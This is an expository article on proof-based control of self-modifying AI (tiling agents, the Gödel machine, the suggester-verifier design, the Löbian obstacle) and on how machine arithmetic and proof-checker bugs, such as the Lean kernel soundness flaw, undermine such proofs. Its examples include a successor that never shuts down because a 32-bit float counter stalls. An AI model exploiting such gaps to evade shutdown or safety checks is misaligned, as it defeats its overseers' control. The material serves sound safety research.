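# Proofs about self-modifying AI and the arithmetic of real machines

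## Self-modifying AI and the case for proving things about successors

A self-modifying AI is an artificial agent that can change or replace its own program. Since the early 2000s, a small body of theoretical work has examined controlling this process by requiring the agent to prove mathematically, before it switches to new code, that the new code keeps some desired property, such as pursuing the same goal. The idea belongs mostly to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents using logic, probability and decision theory.

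A proof of this kind is about a mathematical description, which usually contains integers of any size and real numbers of perfect precision. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it rounds most fractions and has a largest integer. A theorem can therefore be true of the description and still not apply to the machine that runs the new code. Nearly all the evidence on how much this matters comes from a different group of researchers, who verify ordinary programs and neural networks that do not modify themselves. No established literature connects the two subjects.

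### One agent building another

In this literature, an agent is a program that takes in observations and selects actions that serve a goal. Almost any such program changes itself in some way as it runs, if only by storing what it observes, so it is not obvious where self-modification begins. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post announcing a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, asked why a pocket calculator does not count. Another answered that the contents of a calculator's memory change but its rules for acting on them do not, and that self-modification means acquiring new rules. A third pointed out that a machine with fixed rules can emulate one whose rules change, which makes the distinction hard to define formally. This section uses the informal definition.

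When an agent overwrites its program with a new one, the old program can no longer veto or correct anything. Its only influence is its choice of what to install. Theorists therefore analyse the event as if the agent had built a second agent, handed over its sensors and actuators, and shut itself down. They call the new version the *successor* and ask what the old version can establish about it before the handover. When each version builds a similar or slightly better one in a repeating pattern, LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes the agent as "tiling itself".

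The parent usually cannot answer the question by predicting what the successor will do, because if it could predict every move of a more capable reasoner, it would already have that capability. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, conclude that the parent can reason about such a successor only abstractly, from general facts about how the successor chooses. They use formal logic as a model of abstract reasoning because it gives them something concrete to study. In their slides, they also call proofs about AI systems premature while the specifications remain unclear.

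### Formal systems and proof checkers

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language of symbol strings, some axioms (strings that need no proof) and some inference rules, which produce new strings from old ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, produces B from A and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of strings, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier strings by one of the rules. A theorem is the last string of a proof.

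A proof system might have the axioms "only line 12 of the new program sends commands to the motor" and "if only line 12 sends commands to the motor, the motor receives at most one command per cycle". One application of modus ponens then gives the theorem that the motor receives at most one command per cycle. Proofs about real programs run to many thousands of lines, but each line is still either an axiom or the result of applying a rule such as modus ponens to earlier lines.

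A proof checker is a program that goes through the list and confirms that each string is an axiom or follows by a rule. Checking requires no insight into the subject and is routine even if finding the proof took an enormous search. The checker can be short enough for people to inspect carefully. A proof that passes is as good as any other, even if it came from an unreliable or hostile source.

A checked proof shows that the theorem is true if the axioms are, because the rules lead from truths only to truths. Logicians call a system sound when everything it proves is true. The checker cannot check whether "only line 12 sends commands to the motor" is true of the actual program, or whether the number in an axiom behaves like the number in a register. Most of the systems in this literature include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, in which there is no largest number.

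### Small risks over many changes

Engineers mostly establish that software works by testing it, and builders of self-improving systems currently do the same. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that edit their own codebases. Recent systems of this type grow a tree of modified versions and favour the branches that score highest on software engineering benchmarks. The paper identifies a mismatch between a version's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. The system described in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) replaces its evaluator as well as its agents. The evaluator stays fixed during a phase, and at a checkpoint one that does better on trusted examples may replace it. Both systems are named after the Gödel machine, a 2003 design that required proofs, but neither selects its changes by proof.

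The argument against relying on tests is that small risks accumulate over many self-modifications. Yudkowsky's condition is that the total probability of catastrophic failure should have no significant component that arises independently at each modification. A test suite measures average performance on a sample of problems. It gives little information about a rare fault in, for example, the code that represents the agent's goals, and such a fault would affect everything that came afterwards. A comment in the thread describes the aim as a billion successive modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure at any of them.

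The thread attaches no figure to the risk per change, but the arithmetic is short. If each change carries an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of surviving n changes is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). Let p be one in a billion, which most engineers would regard as superb, and let n be a billion. Then

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

The line of successors has about a 37% chance of getting through. The result is very sensitive to p:

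| Independent risk per change | Chance of surviving a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 37% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 90% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 99% |

Testing cannot easily supply numbers of that size. If a successor fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes m trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^m, and this falls below 5% only when m exceeds roughly 3/p. To rule out a risk above 10⁻¹¹ at the usual 95% confidence, a tester would need some 300 billion clean trials for every single change. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions the successor later meets. A comment in the thread makes this last point in statistical terms: unless test cases and later cases are independent draws from one distribution, every shift of context breaks the guarantee. (A reply notes that some statistical tests do without the assumption.)

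With proofs, the risk of failure need not grow with each self-modification. As Yudkowsky puts it, proofs are as strong as their axioms, and if the axioms are true, they add no significant probability of failure per step. Suppose every proof in the sequence uses the same axioms, the checker works, and there is a 1% chance that some axiom is false. The chance that all the theorems hold is then at least 99%, whether the agent makes one change or a billion, because all the proofs share the same risk of a false axiom.

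The argument depends largely on two assumptions, that the axioms are true of the system that actually runs and that the checker executes correctly every time. Yudkowsky defends proof only for certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of development. His reason is that at least the early changes take place inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment that logic can describe unusually well. The case for proof therefore depends partly on the description of the chip, including its arithmetic.

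### Doubts about the argument

Readers of the 2013 post objected to several parts of the argument. One pointed out that the risks need not be constant. If they are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total probability of failure stays below 2% (it is about 1.1%). This is correct, because an infinite series of independent risks, each less than certain, leaves a positive chance of survival whenever their sum is finite. Another reader asked what would make the risks fall, and considered outside help from people or lesser AIs, but found it implausible that there would be enough. The objection shows that independent risks need not add up to certain failure, but it doesn't provide a way to make them fall.

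A statistician in the thread proposed a different tool, the submartingale. Let X be a measure of the agent's quality between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent catastrophe. Suppose the agent makes only changes after which the expected value of X is at least its present value. Since X never exceeds 1, its expected value at any later time is at most the probability that it is still above 0. That probability therefore never drops below the starting value of X, so an agent that begins at X = 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. The commenter who spelled this out doubted that it helped, because it restates the goal of bounding total risk without showing how to build an agent that satisfies the condition. The statistician replied that a restatement can still suggest criteria for action, such as accepting a risk only when it yields information that lowers later risks. He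 was right that proof is not the only logically conceivable way to stop risks accumulating, but nobody in the exchange had a measure X for a real system.

He also doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or that it could. Others questioned whether the model was relevant at all, since the first general AI might be a collection of interacting modules with no explicit utility function, and research on logical agents might not apply to it. Yudkowsky concedes in his post that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defends it by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is confused about the game in a way that would also defeat any attempt at a practical program. This is a reason to study the problem, but it does not show that future systems will use proofs, and the coding agents of 2026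 do not use them.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber 2003, revised until 2006) gives the most detailed design for an agent that rewrites itself based on proofs. The machine runs in discrete cycles, and its whole state is a string of bits. Its initial program has one part that deals with the environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The first part can be any existing learning algorithm.

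The searcher starts from axioms that describe the initial program, what is known about the environment, the costs and rewards, the utility function (typically the expected sum of future rewards), and how each hardware instruction changes the state. It also uses standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus and probability. The searcher then tries short programs that generate proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append axiom number n" or "apply rule k to lines m and n", so they cannot add an incorrect line.

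At some point the searcher may come upon a candidate rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In outline it reads

u(state with switchbit = 1) > u(state with switchbit = 0),

where u is the utility function and the switchbit decides whether the machine runs the rewrite. The left side is the utility of switching at a specified time, the right side that of carrying on with the present program. Once the machine has the proof, and provided enough time remains, it sets the bit and hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware. The proof searcher itself is open to replacement.

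Schmidhuber argues that this rule won't trap the machine in the first small improvement it finds, because carrying on includes continuing the search. The right-hand side therefore already counts every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a proof of the target theorem shows that switching now beats waiting. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, it is enough to show that the time saved over a long life exceeds the time spent on the change.

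The optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the machine must forgo any improvement that it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. Schmidhuber pays more attention to hardware than most of the later literature does. One sample axiom describes a 64-bit instruction pointer that increases by one each cycle, but it applies only while the value is less than 2⁶⁴ − 1, so it doesn't cover overflow. The utility function, however, takes real numbers as values. Schmidhuber also grants that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic version would use statements that are true with a given probability. This matters for the accumulation argument because an independent chance of hardware error at each step is the kind of risk that proof was meant to remove.

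### The suggester-verifier agent

The design that Kumar and Fallenstein describe separates the clever part of an agent from the part that has to be right. A suggester, which can be as complicated as its builders like and which nobody needs to trust, computes a command and a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A verifier, small and simple, checks the proof. On each occasion the agent goes through three steps:

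1. Run the suggester on the current observation and the default command. It returns a proposed command and a proof.
2. If the verifier accepts the proof, output the proposed command.
3. Otherwise output the default.

If the suggester returns nonsense, the agent only misses an opportunity. Safety depends entirely on the verifier, the statement it checks and the default. The guarantee is only that the agent does no worse than the default, so an agent with a harmful default could satisfy it while doing harm. The command can also install a successor, in which case the proof has to cover the successor's behavior. Kumar and Fallenstein chose this design for robots in a simulated world, Botworld, and had a partial correctness proof in 2017.

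The Gödel machine also has a fallback, since it keeps its present program until it finds a proof. But its proof searcher can be rewritten from the start, whereas the suggester-verifier agent keeps a fixed division between the suggester, which may be wrong, and the verifier, which must not be. This division makes the agent easier to reason about, and the safety of its successor seems to follow almost immediately. The successor will have the same architecture, so it will take only actions that it has proved to be safe, and therefore its actions will be safe.

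### The Löbian obstacle

The last step of that argument fails. It passes from "the successor has a proof that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", and a parent that reasons in the same formal system as the successor cannot make this inference in general. Write T for the system, T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, inside T, that a T-proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic, applies to any such system that contains basic arithmetic:

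if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for those φ that it can prove anyway. If T is consistent, there are therefore statements for which it cannot prove this implication, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the implication would mean that T never proves it, which is equivalent to T being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Researchers who study self-modifying AI call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

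Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) gives an example. A machine M may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. To save effort, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and reports when it has proved A. When the report arrives, M still cannot act, because it has learned that A is provable but cannot derive A from this. The best it can do is fetch the proof and check every line, even though the check is certain to succeed.

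This is a nuisance with an assistant but worse with a successor, because the parent has to decide before the successor has produced any proofs to retrieve. An obvious fix is to let M act on "A is provable" as readily as on A. Weaver shows that this works for the assistant but leaves other cases unresolved. M may be able to prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for all n, and no consistent system of the relevant kind avoids this problem for every A. Kumar and Fallenstein list partial solutions, including model polymorphism and a descending series of systems in which each can justify trust only in a weaker one.

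### Self-trust and arithmetic

The Löbian obstacle is a problem of self-trust, about whether an agent can believe what its successor proves. Here, "believe" means that the agent's formal system can derive φ from the fact that the successor has proved φ. Even if the agent can do this, the arithmetic problem remains. This is the problem of whether a theorem correctly proved about the successor's *design*, its mathematical description, also holds for the program running on its actual hardware.

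A complete solution to the problem of self-trust would not solve the problem of machine arithmetic. Suppose a parent AI is fully justified in accepting its successor's proofs, and the successor's safety depends on a counter that always increases. If the counter is a natural number, the proof is short, because n + 1 is always greater than n. But if the running program stores the counter in 64 bits and wraps round to zero after the maximum value, the counter decreases even though every step of the proof is valid.

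Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, whatever hardware is used, so a computer with unlimited memory and exact arithmetic would still face the full obstacle. Describing a 64-bit machine exactly does not avoid it either. To reason about a successor that acts on proofs, the parent must reason about proofs of any length, and the standard way to do so is to code them as natural numbers. Unlimited integers are therefore suitable for describing the machine's logic, although its registers hold only integers of limited size.

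The accumulation argument does connect the two problems. Proof limits the total risk because every generation relies on the same axioms, but they would also all share any false axiom about machine arithmetic. An agent that had overcome the Löbian obstacle would pass such an axiom on to its successors along with the true ones, and every proof in the sequence would still pass a proof checker.

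## How machine numbers differ from the numbers in a proof

Proofs and programs use the same symbols for arithmetic. In a proof, x + y is the exact sum of two mathematical numbers, which always exists, while in a program it is an instruction that takes two patterns of bits and returns a third, usually of the same length. The results agree or nearly agree for most everyday values, but not for all values, so an axiom that equates them is false. How much this harms a proof depends on the type of number and on which law of arithmetic the proof uses.

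### The numbers in a proof

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and Peano arithmetic builds them from zero and the operation of adding one. The integers also include the negative whole numbers, so subtracting one integer from another always gives an integer. The real numbers include the fractions and the irrational numbers, such as √2 and π.

School algebra takes the laws of the real numbers for granted. Addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). For any a and b, exactly one of a < b, a = b and a > b is true. If a < b, then a + c < b + c. The naturals, integers and reals are idealised number types, with no limits on size or precision. A proof can therefore use their laws at any line, however large the numbers are or however many digits they need.

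A processor works on numbers of a fixed width, most often 32 or 64 bits. Thirty-two bits have 2³² possible patterns, about 4.3 billion, so a 32-bit format can represent at most that many different numbers. Software can store larger or more precise numbers by using more memory for each, but this is slower, and most programs use the processor's own formats. Arithmetic on numbers in these formats is called *machine arithmetic*.

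### Fixed-width integers and fixed-point numbers

A signed 32-bit integer can take any value from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Addition, subtraction and multiplication are exact as long as the result lies in this range. A result outside it *overflows*. Java keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which changes the result by a multiple of 2³², so 2,147,483,647 + 1 gives −2,147,483,648. Some languages raise an error instead. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may handle it in any way.

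Arithmetic that wraps round in this way still obeys many algebraic laws. Addition remains associative, for example, because it works like adding hours on a clock with 2³² hours. But laws about order fail. The inequality x + 1 > x holds for every signed 32-bit integer except the largest, for which x + 1 is the smallest number in the format.

Fixed-point numbers represent fractions by giving integers an agreed scale. If the unit is a thousandth, the integer 1,250 stands for 1.25. Sums are exact if they fit, but products generally need rounding to the nearest unit. The drawback, described in Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), is that the programmer has to analyse the calculation beforehand and insert scale factors to keep every number in range. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, mentions fixed-point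 arithmetic as an interesting alternative because its rounding error has a known bound. Most numerical software uses floating point.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is the binary version of scientific notation. It consists of a sign, a *significand* that holds the digits, and an *exponent* that says where the binary point goes. Nearly all modern processors follow IEEE 754, a standard from 1985 that fixes the formats and the results of the basic operations. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey of the subject, write a number in such a format as

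x = M · 2^(e − p + 1),

where M is an integer with at most p binary digits and the exponent e lies between two fixed limits. In the 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, 8 the exponent and 23 the significand. The precision p is 24 rather than 23, because the first binary digit of an ordinary ("normal") number is always 1 and the format does not need to store it. The 64-bit format has 11 bits for the exponent and a precision of 53.

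The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In Higham's toy system, which has three-digit binary significands, the numbers from 1 to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, those from 2 to 4 are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the largest are 4, 5, 6 and 7. In the 32-bit format, the gap is 2⁻²³ just above 1, about a ten-millionth, but it reaches 2 at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, so the format has no odd integers beyond that point. Many simple decimal fractions are missing too. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, so a program that contains the constant 0.1 starts with a slightly different number from the one in the proof.

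The smallest positive normal number in the toy system is 0.25, which would leave a wide gap next to zero. The *subnormal* numbers 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.1875 fill that gap evenly. Subnormal numbers have fewer significant digits than normal numbers, and some processors replace them with zero to save time.

IEEE 754 also defines values that are not real numbers. Overflow gives plus or minus infinity, and so does dividing a nonzero number by zero. Operations with no sensible answer, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞ or the square root of −1, give NaN, short for "not a number". By default the processor sets a warning flag and continues, and most later operations on a NaN return NaN. The standard also has two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal. But 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞, so x = y does not imply 1/x = 1/y.

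### The rounding model

The sum or product of two floating-point numbers is usually not a floating-point number. IEEE 754 therefore requires each basic operation to return the exact result rounded to a number in the format, normally the nearest one. If the exact result lies halfway between two neighbouring numbers, the default is to choose the one whose last binary digit is zero.

The size of the error follows from the spacing. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighbouring numbers are 2^(e−p+1) apart, so rounding to the nearest moves a result by at most half of that, 2^(e−p). The result itself is at least 2^e. Its relative error is therefore at most 2^(−p), a quantity known as the *unit roundoff*, u. In symbols,

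fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u,

where op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and fl(x op y) is the computed result. The value of d differs from one operation to the next, and an analyst usually knows only its bound. This equation is the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. Wilkinson, a pioneer of numerical analysis, was already using it in 1960, and as Boldo and colleagues note, most analysis of rounding errors still relies on it.

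The model applies to one operation at a time. For example, the computed value of (a + b) + c is ((a + b)(1 + d₁) + c)(1 + d₂), with a separate unknown for each addition. The model limits the error of each step relative to that step's exact result, but it does not directly limit the relative error of the whole calculation, which can be much larger.

The derivation also assumes that the result lies between the smallest normal number and the largest finite one. That range varies greatly between formats:

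| Format | Unit roundoff | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit IEEE | 2⁻¹¹ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit IEEE | 2⁻²⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 64-bit IEEE | 2⁻⁵³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Below the normal range the numbers stop getting closer together, so rounding can remove a large part of a result or all of it, which is called *underflow*. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives 0 instead of 2⁻²⁰⁰, a relative error of 100%. But Boldo and colleagues show that sums and differences are exact whenever the result is subnormal. For products and quotients, analysts can correct the model by adding a second, absolute error term of at most half the smallest subnormal number.

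Recent papers handle this differently. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) includes the second term, while *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) uses the simple equation and explicitly assumes that neither overflow nor underflow occurs. Both leave out overflow, which no small error term can account for, because no finite d satisfies the equation when the computed result is infinite and the exact one is finite.

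A calculation can overflow partway through even when its final answer is well within range. Boldo and colleagues give the example of √(x² + y²) in 64-bit arithmetic, with x = 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and y = 2⁵¹². The true answer is 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, which the format can represent exactly, but y² overflows and the program returns infinity.

An infinite result at least looks wrong, but the error in the paper's second example, x²/√(x³ + 1), is harder to notice. At x = 2⁴⁰⁰ the true value is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The machine computes x² correctly, but x³ overflows to infinity, and dividing a finite number by infinity gives an ordinary-looking zero. The processor does set its overflow flag, but according to the paper, it is almost hopeless to check the flags on modern hardware without losing much speed.

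Such failures are relatively rare in 64-bit arithmetic, but they can happen quickly in the small formats that developers use to train neural networks. In the 16-bit IEEE format, 300 × 300 overflows. Engineers introduced bfloat16 largely for this reason. It has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format, but at most three significant decimal digits.

### Laws that fail in floating point

Even without overflow or underflow, rounding breaks laws that proofs use constantly. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between the nearest representable numbers, 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. It rounds to 2²⁴, so the answer is 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, every step is exact and the answer is 1. Whether x + 1 equals x for a given x therefore depends on the format.

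A program that counts by adding one in 32-bit floating point will reach 16,777,216 and stay there. Boldo and colleagues describe the same effect in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The exact sum grows without limit, but the computed sum eventually stops changing because each new term is too small to move it to the next number in the format.

Floating-point arithmetic still obeys a weaker law, that x + 1 is never less than x. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and it leaves any number already in the format unchanged. Since x + 1 is at least x before rounding, it is also at least x afterwards. A floating-point counter can therefore stop but never go backwards, whereas an integer counter that wraps round increases to its maximum and then drops to the smallest number in its format. A proof that only needs the counter never to decrease can rely on a floating-point counter,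 but not on an integer counter that wraps round.

Addition also stops being associative, so the *operation order* can affect the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ is 0, because the 1 disappears in the first step. If the program does the subtraction first, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 is 1. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't change the result, but regrouping a longer sum can. Neural network computations consist largely of long sums, which hardware splits among many processing units. The order can then change from run to run, and, as Szász and colleagues point out, the same network can return different outputs for the same input.

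For real numbers a and b, one of a < b, a = b and a > b must be true. On a machine, if either value is NaN, all three comparisons are false. A NaN isn't even equal to itself. Suppose one robot controller stops the arm if force > limit, and another lets it move only if force ≤ limit. These rules are equivalent in a proof about real numbers. But if the force reading is NaN, the first controller keeps the arm moving and the second stops it.

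A single formula can also give different answers depending on how often the machine rounds. Many processors have a *fused multiply-add*, an instruction that computes ax + b and rounds once at the end, whereas separate multiplication and addition round twice. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a paper about a verified floating-point library, gives an example with a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1 in a custom format with 16 bits of precision. The exact product ax is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸. Separate multiplication rounds this to 1, and adding b then gives 0. The fused instruction keeps the exact product until it has added b, so it returns the correct value, −2⁻¹⁸.

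The ordinary 32-bit format is precise enough to get this example right either way, but if we replace 2⁻⁹ with 2⁻¹³, the separate operations give 0 and the fused one gives −2⁻²⁶.

The fused result is more accurate in this example, but it can break a program that relied on two roundings. Higham discusses the expression √(b² − ac), which comes up in solving quadratic equations. If b² ≥ ac and the machine rounds both products, the rounded b² is still at least as large as the rounded ac, so the difference cannot be negative. If the machine rounds b² and then uses a fused instruction for the rest, the difference can be slightly below zero when b² equals ac, and the square root is then NaN. Programmers often do not control which version they get. According to Boldo and colleagues, the C and Fortran standards let a compiler use the fused instruction even for x·x − x·x, where the result is often not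 zero.

Floating-point subtraction of two positive numbers is exact if neither is more than twice the other. Any errors already in the two numbers remain, however, and may be large compared with the difference. George and colleagues add that the exactness depends on subnormal numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, subtracting 2⁻¹²⁶ from 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ gives 2⁻¹²⁷, which is subnormal. A processor that replaces subnormals with zero would return 0 instead, so a program that checked x ≠ y before dividing by x − y would still divide by zero.

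### Binary search

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described an integer error in one of the most familiar algorithms in computing. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The program keeps two positions, low and high, such that the value lies between them if it is in the list at all. In each round it computes

mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down,

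looks at the element in that position, and discards the half that cannot contain the value.

The proof of correctness depends on mid lying between low and high, since otherwise the program might look outside the list. This is easy to show for integers. Since low ≤ high, low + high is between 2·low and 2·high, so halving it and rounding down gives a result between low and high. Jon Bentley presented such a program in *Programming Pearls* (1986). Bloch, who had attended Bentley's lectures as a student, recounts that Bentley proved it correct and then tested it.

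With 32-bit integers, let low be 1,500,000,000 and high 1,600,000,000. Their sum, 3,100,000,000, is above the maximum of 2,147,483,647, so it wraps round to 3,100,000,000 − 2³² = −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648. Java stops with an error because no list has a negative position. In C, the program may read unrelated memory, with unpredictable results. The error can occur only in lists of about a billion elements or more. Bloch calls lists of that size inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. His own version, in Java's standard library, had the same fault for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

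One remedy is to compute low + (high − low)/2. Both positions lie between 0 and 2³¹ − 1, so the difference fits in the format, and the result is no larger than high. No step overflows, so the machine's answer is the same as it would be with unbounded integers. In 2008 Bloch changed the published correction for C and C++ after a reader pointed out that it relied on signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined.

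Bloch concludes that proving a program correct is not enough and that programmers must also test it. The example only partly supports this, because Bentley's program had also passed its tests, and exposing the fault would have required a list of a billion elements. A proof about 32-bit integers would have failed at the line that computes mid, because nothing in the program guarantees that low + high is at most 2³¹ − 1.

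*A survey of binary search* reports that Bloch's post led to many discussions about whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. Either way, the theorem about the midpoint is true. The calculation that gave −1,194,967,296 is not a counterexample, because that number is not the sum of the two integers. The proof was valid, but applying it to the program requires a separate assumption that the program's + is the same operation as the theorem's +. Programmers rarely write this assumption down, and it was false here because the numbers in the computer are not the numbers in the proof.

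For fixed-width integers, a condition on size is enough to make the theorem apply. In a list with fewer than 2³⁰ elements, low + high always fits in 32 bits, so the midpoint theorem describes the program exactly. A size condition is generally not enough for floating-point arithmetic, because rounding affects numbers of every size. For example, 0.1 cannot be represented exactly in binary. A theorem about floating-point numbers often has to make a different claim from the one about real numbers, such as fl(x + 1) ≥ x instead of x + 1 > x, and even that is false when x is NaN.

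## From a theorem about a design to the behaviour of a running successor

A theorem about a successor's design does not by itself establish anything about the successor that will run. To get from one to the other, a parent agent needs an argument with four premises:

1. The design has the property, with its numbers understood as naturals, integers or reals.
2. The program refines the design, which means roughly that it does only what the design allows.
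3. The property survives the change from idealised numbers to machine numbers.
4. The machine executes the program as written.

If all four premises are true, the running successor has the property. The literature on self-modification concentrates on the first, and the other three come from program verification. The combined argument is a reconstruction, and neither field has published it in this form.

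Suppose a successor has to shut down after 20,000,000 steps. Its design has a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, and the successor stops when the counter reaches 20,000,000. A short induction proves that the counter is n after n steps, so the successor stops on time. The program follows the design line by line, but the programmer has stored the counter as a 32-bit floating-point number. Such a counter stalls at 16,777,216, so the test "counter ≥ 20,000,000" is never true and the successor never shuts down.

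The theorem about the design is true, the code matches the design, and the processor adds correctly under IEEE 754. Only the third premise is false. Testing could easily miss the fault, since a trial with a limit of 10,000,000 steps would pass. At a thousand steps a second, the counter takes about four hours and forty minutes to stall. A 32-bit integer or a 64-bit floating-point number would have worked. So would the Gödel machine's clock, which Schmidhuber describes as a bit string that holds the exact time in binary and can grow as time passes.

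### Refinement

A *refinement proof* shows that a program behaves only in ways its specification allows. If every behaviour the specification allows has some property, then every behaviour of the program has it too. One well-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Its developers, Trustworthy Systems, explain functional correctness as meaning that the formal specification includes all the behaviours of the C source code. The original proof by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct, which is the fourth premise. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler and linker.

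*Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020) treats a program as a set of states with operations, each of which takes a state and an input and returns a new state and an output. If every operation always gives exactly one result, refinement means that any sequence of operations produces outputs that the design could also produce. The usual proof uses a *gluing relation*, which pairs states of the program with states of the design. It shows that the starting states are paired, and that applying an operation to both states in a pair gives the same output and another pair. Induction then extends the result to sequences of any length.

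For the step counter, the obvious gluing relation pairs a floating-point number c with a natural number n whenever c = n. Both start at 0, and adding one to each keeps them equal until they reach 16,777,216. The next addition increases n but leaves c unchanged, so a refinement proof that modelled the program's arithmetic bit by bit would fail there and reveal the fault. Such a proof already includes the premise about number types in the refinement.

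The third premise becomes separate when the verifier reads the program's "+" as exact addition, a common simplification. *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) calls this simplification better than nothing where tools lack floating-point support, and compares it to ignoring integer overflow. *On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013) distinguishes the *ideal* program, the code as it would run with real numbers and no rounding, from the *actual* program, the same code as it runs in finite precision. In the four-premise argument, refinement connects the design to the ideal program, and the third premise connects the ideal program to the actual one.

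A gluing relation based on equality rarely works for a calculation that rounds, because the computed and exact values differ almost from the start. A looser relation could pair a computed value c with a real number x whenever they differ by at most some small amount. But the outputs would then differ slightly too, so whether the successor keeps its property depends on whether that difference is enough to violate it.

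### Wrong specifications and faulty proof checkers

Proofs can mislead for reasons unrelated to machine arithmetic. One way to check whether arithmetic caused a failure is to imagine the same program running on a computer with exact arithmetic and unlimited memory. The stalled counter would work correctly on such a computer, so its failure is arithmetical.

Now suppose the builders wanted a limit of 2,000,000 steps but typed an extra zero. The successor runs ten times too long on either computer, because the specification is wrong. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish exactly what people stated, which may not be what they meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on defective theorem statements, includes an extreme case, a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. No number satisfies both, so any conclusion follows and the theorem is useless.

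That paper concerns Lean, a widely used proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", or of any other statement. According to an article excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. A parent that relied on this kernel might have accepted a successor with no shutdown rule because of a "proof" that it had one, and exact arithmetic would not have prevented this.

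Two other Lean bugs are harder to classify. Lean can evaluate a definition by logical rules or, with a command called native_decide, by running compiled code and trusting the answer. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported a 64-bit integer that the kernel proved equal to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 but the compiled code evaluated as 1. Together, the two results prove a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a similar mismatch. For a one-byte piece of text at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

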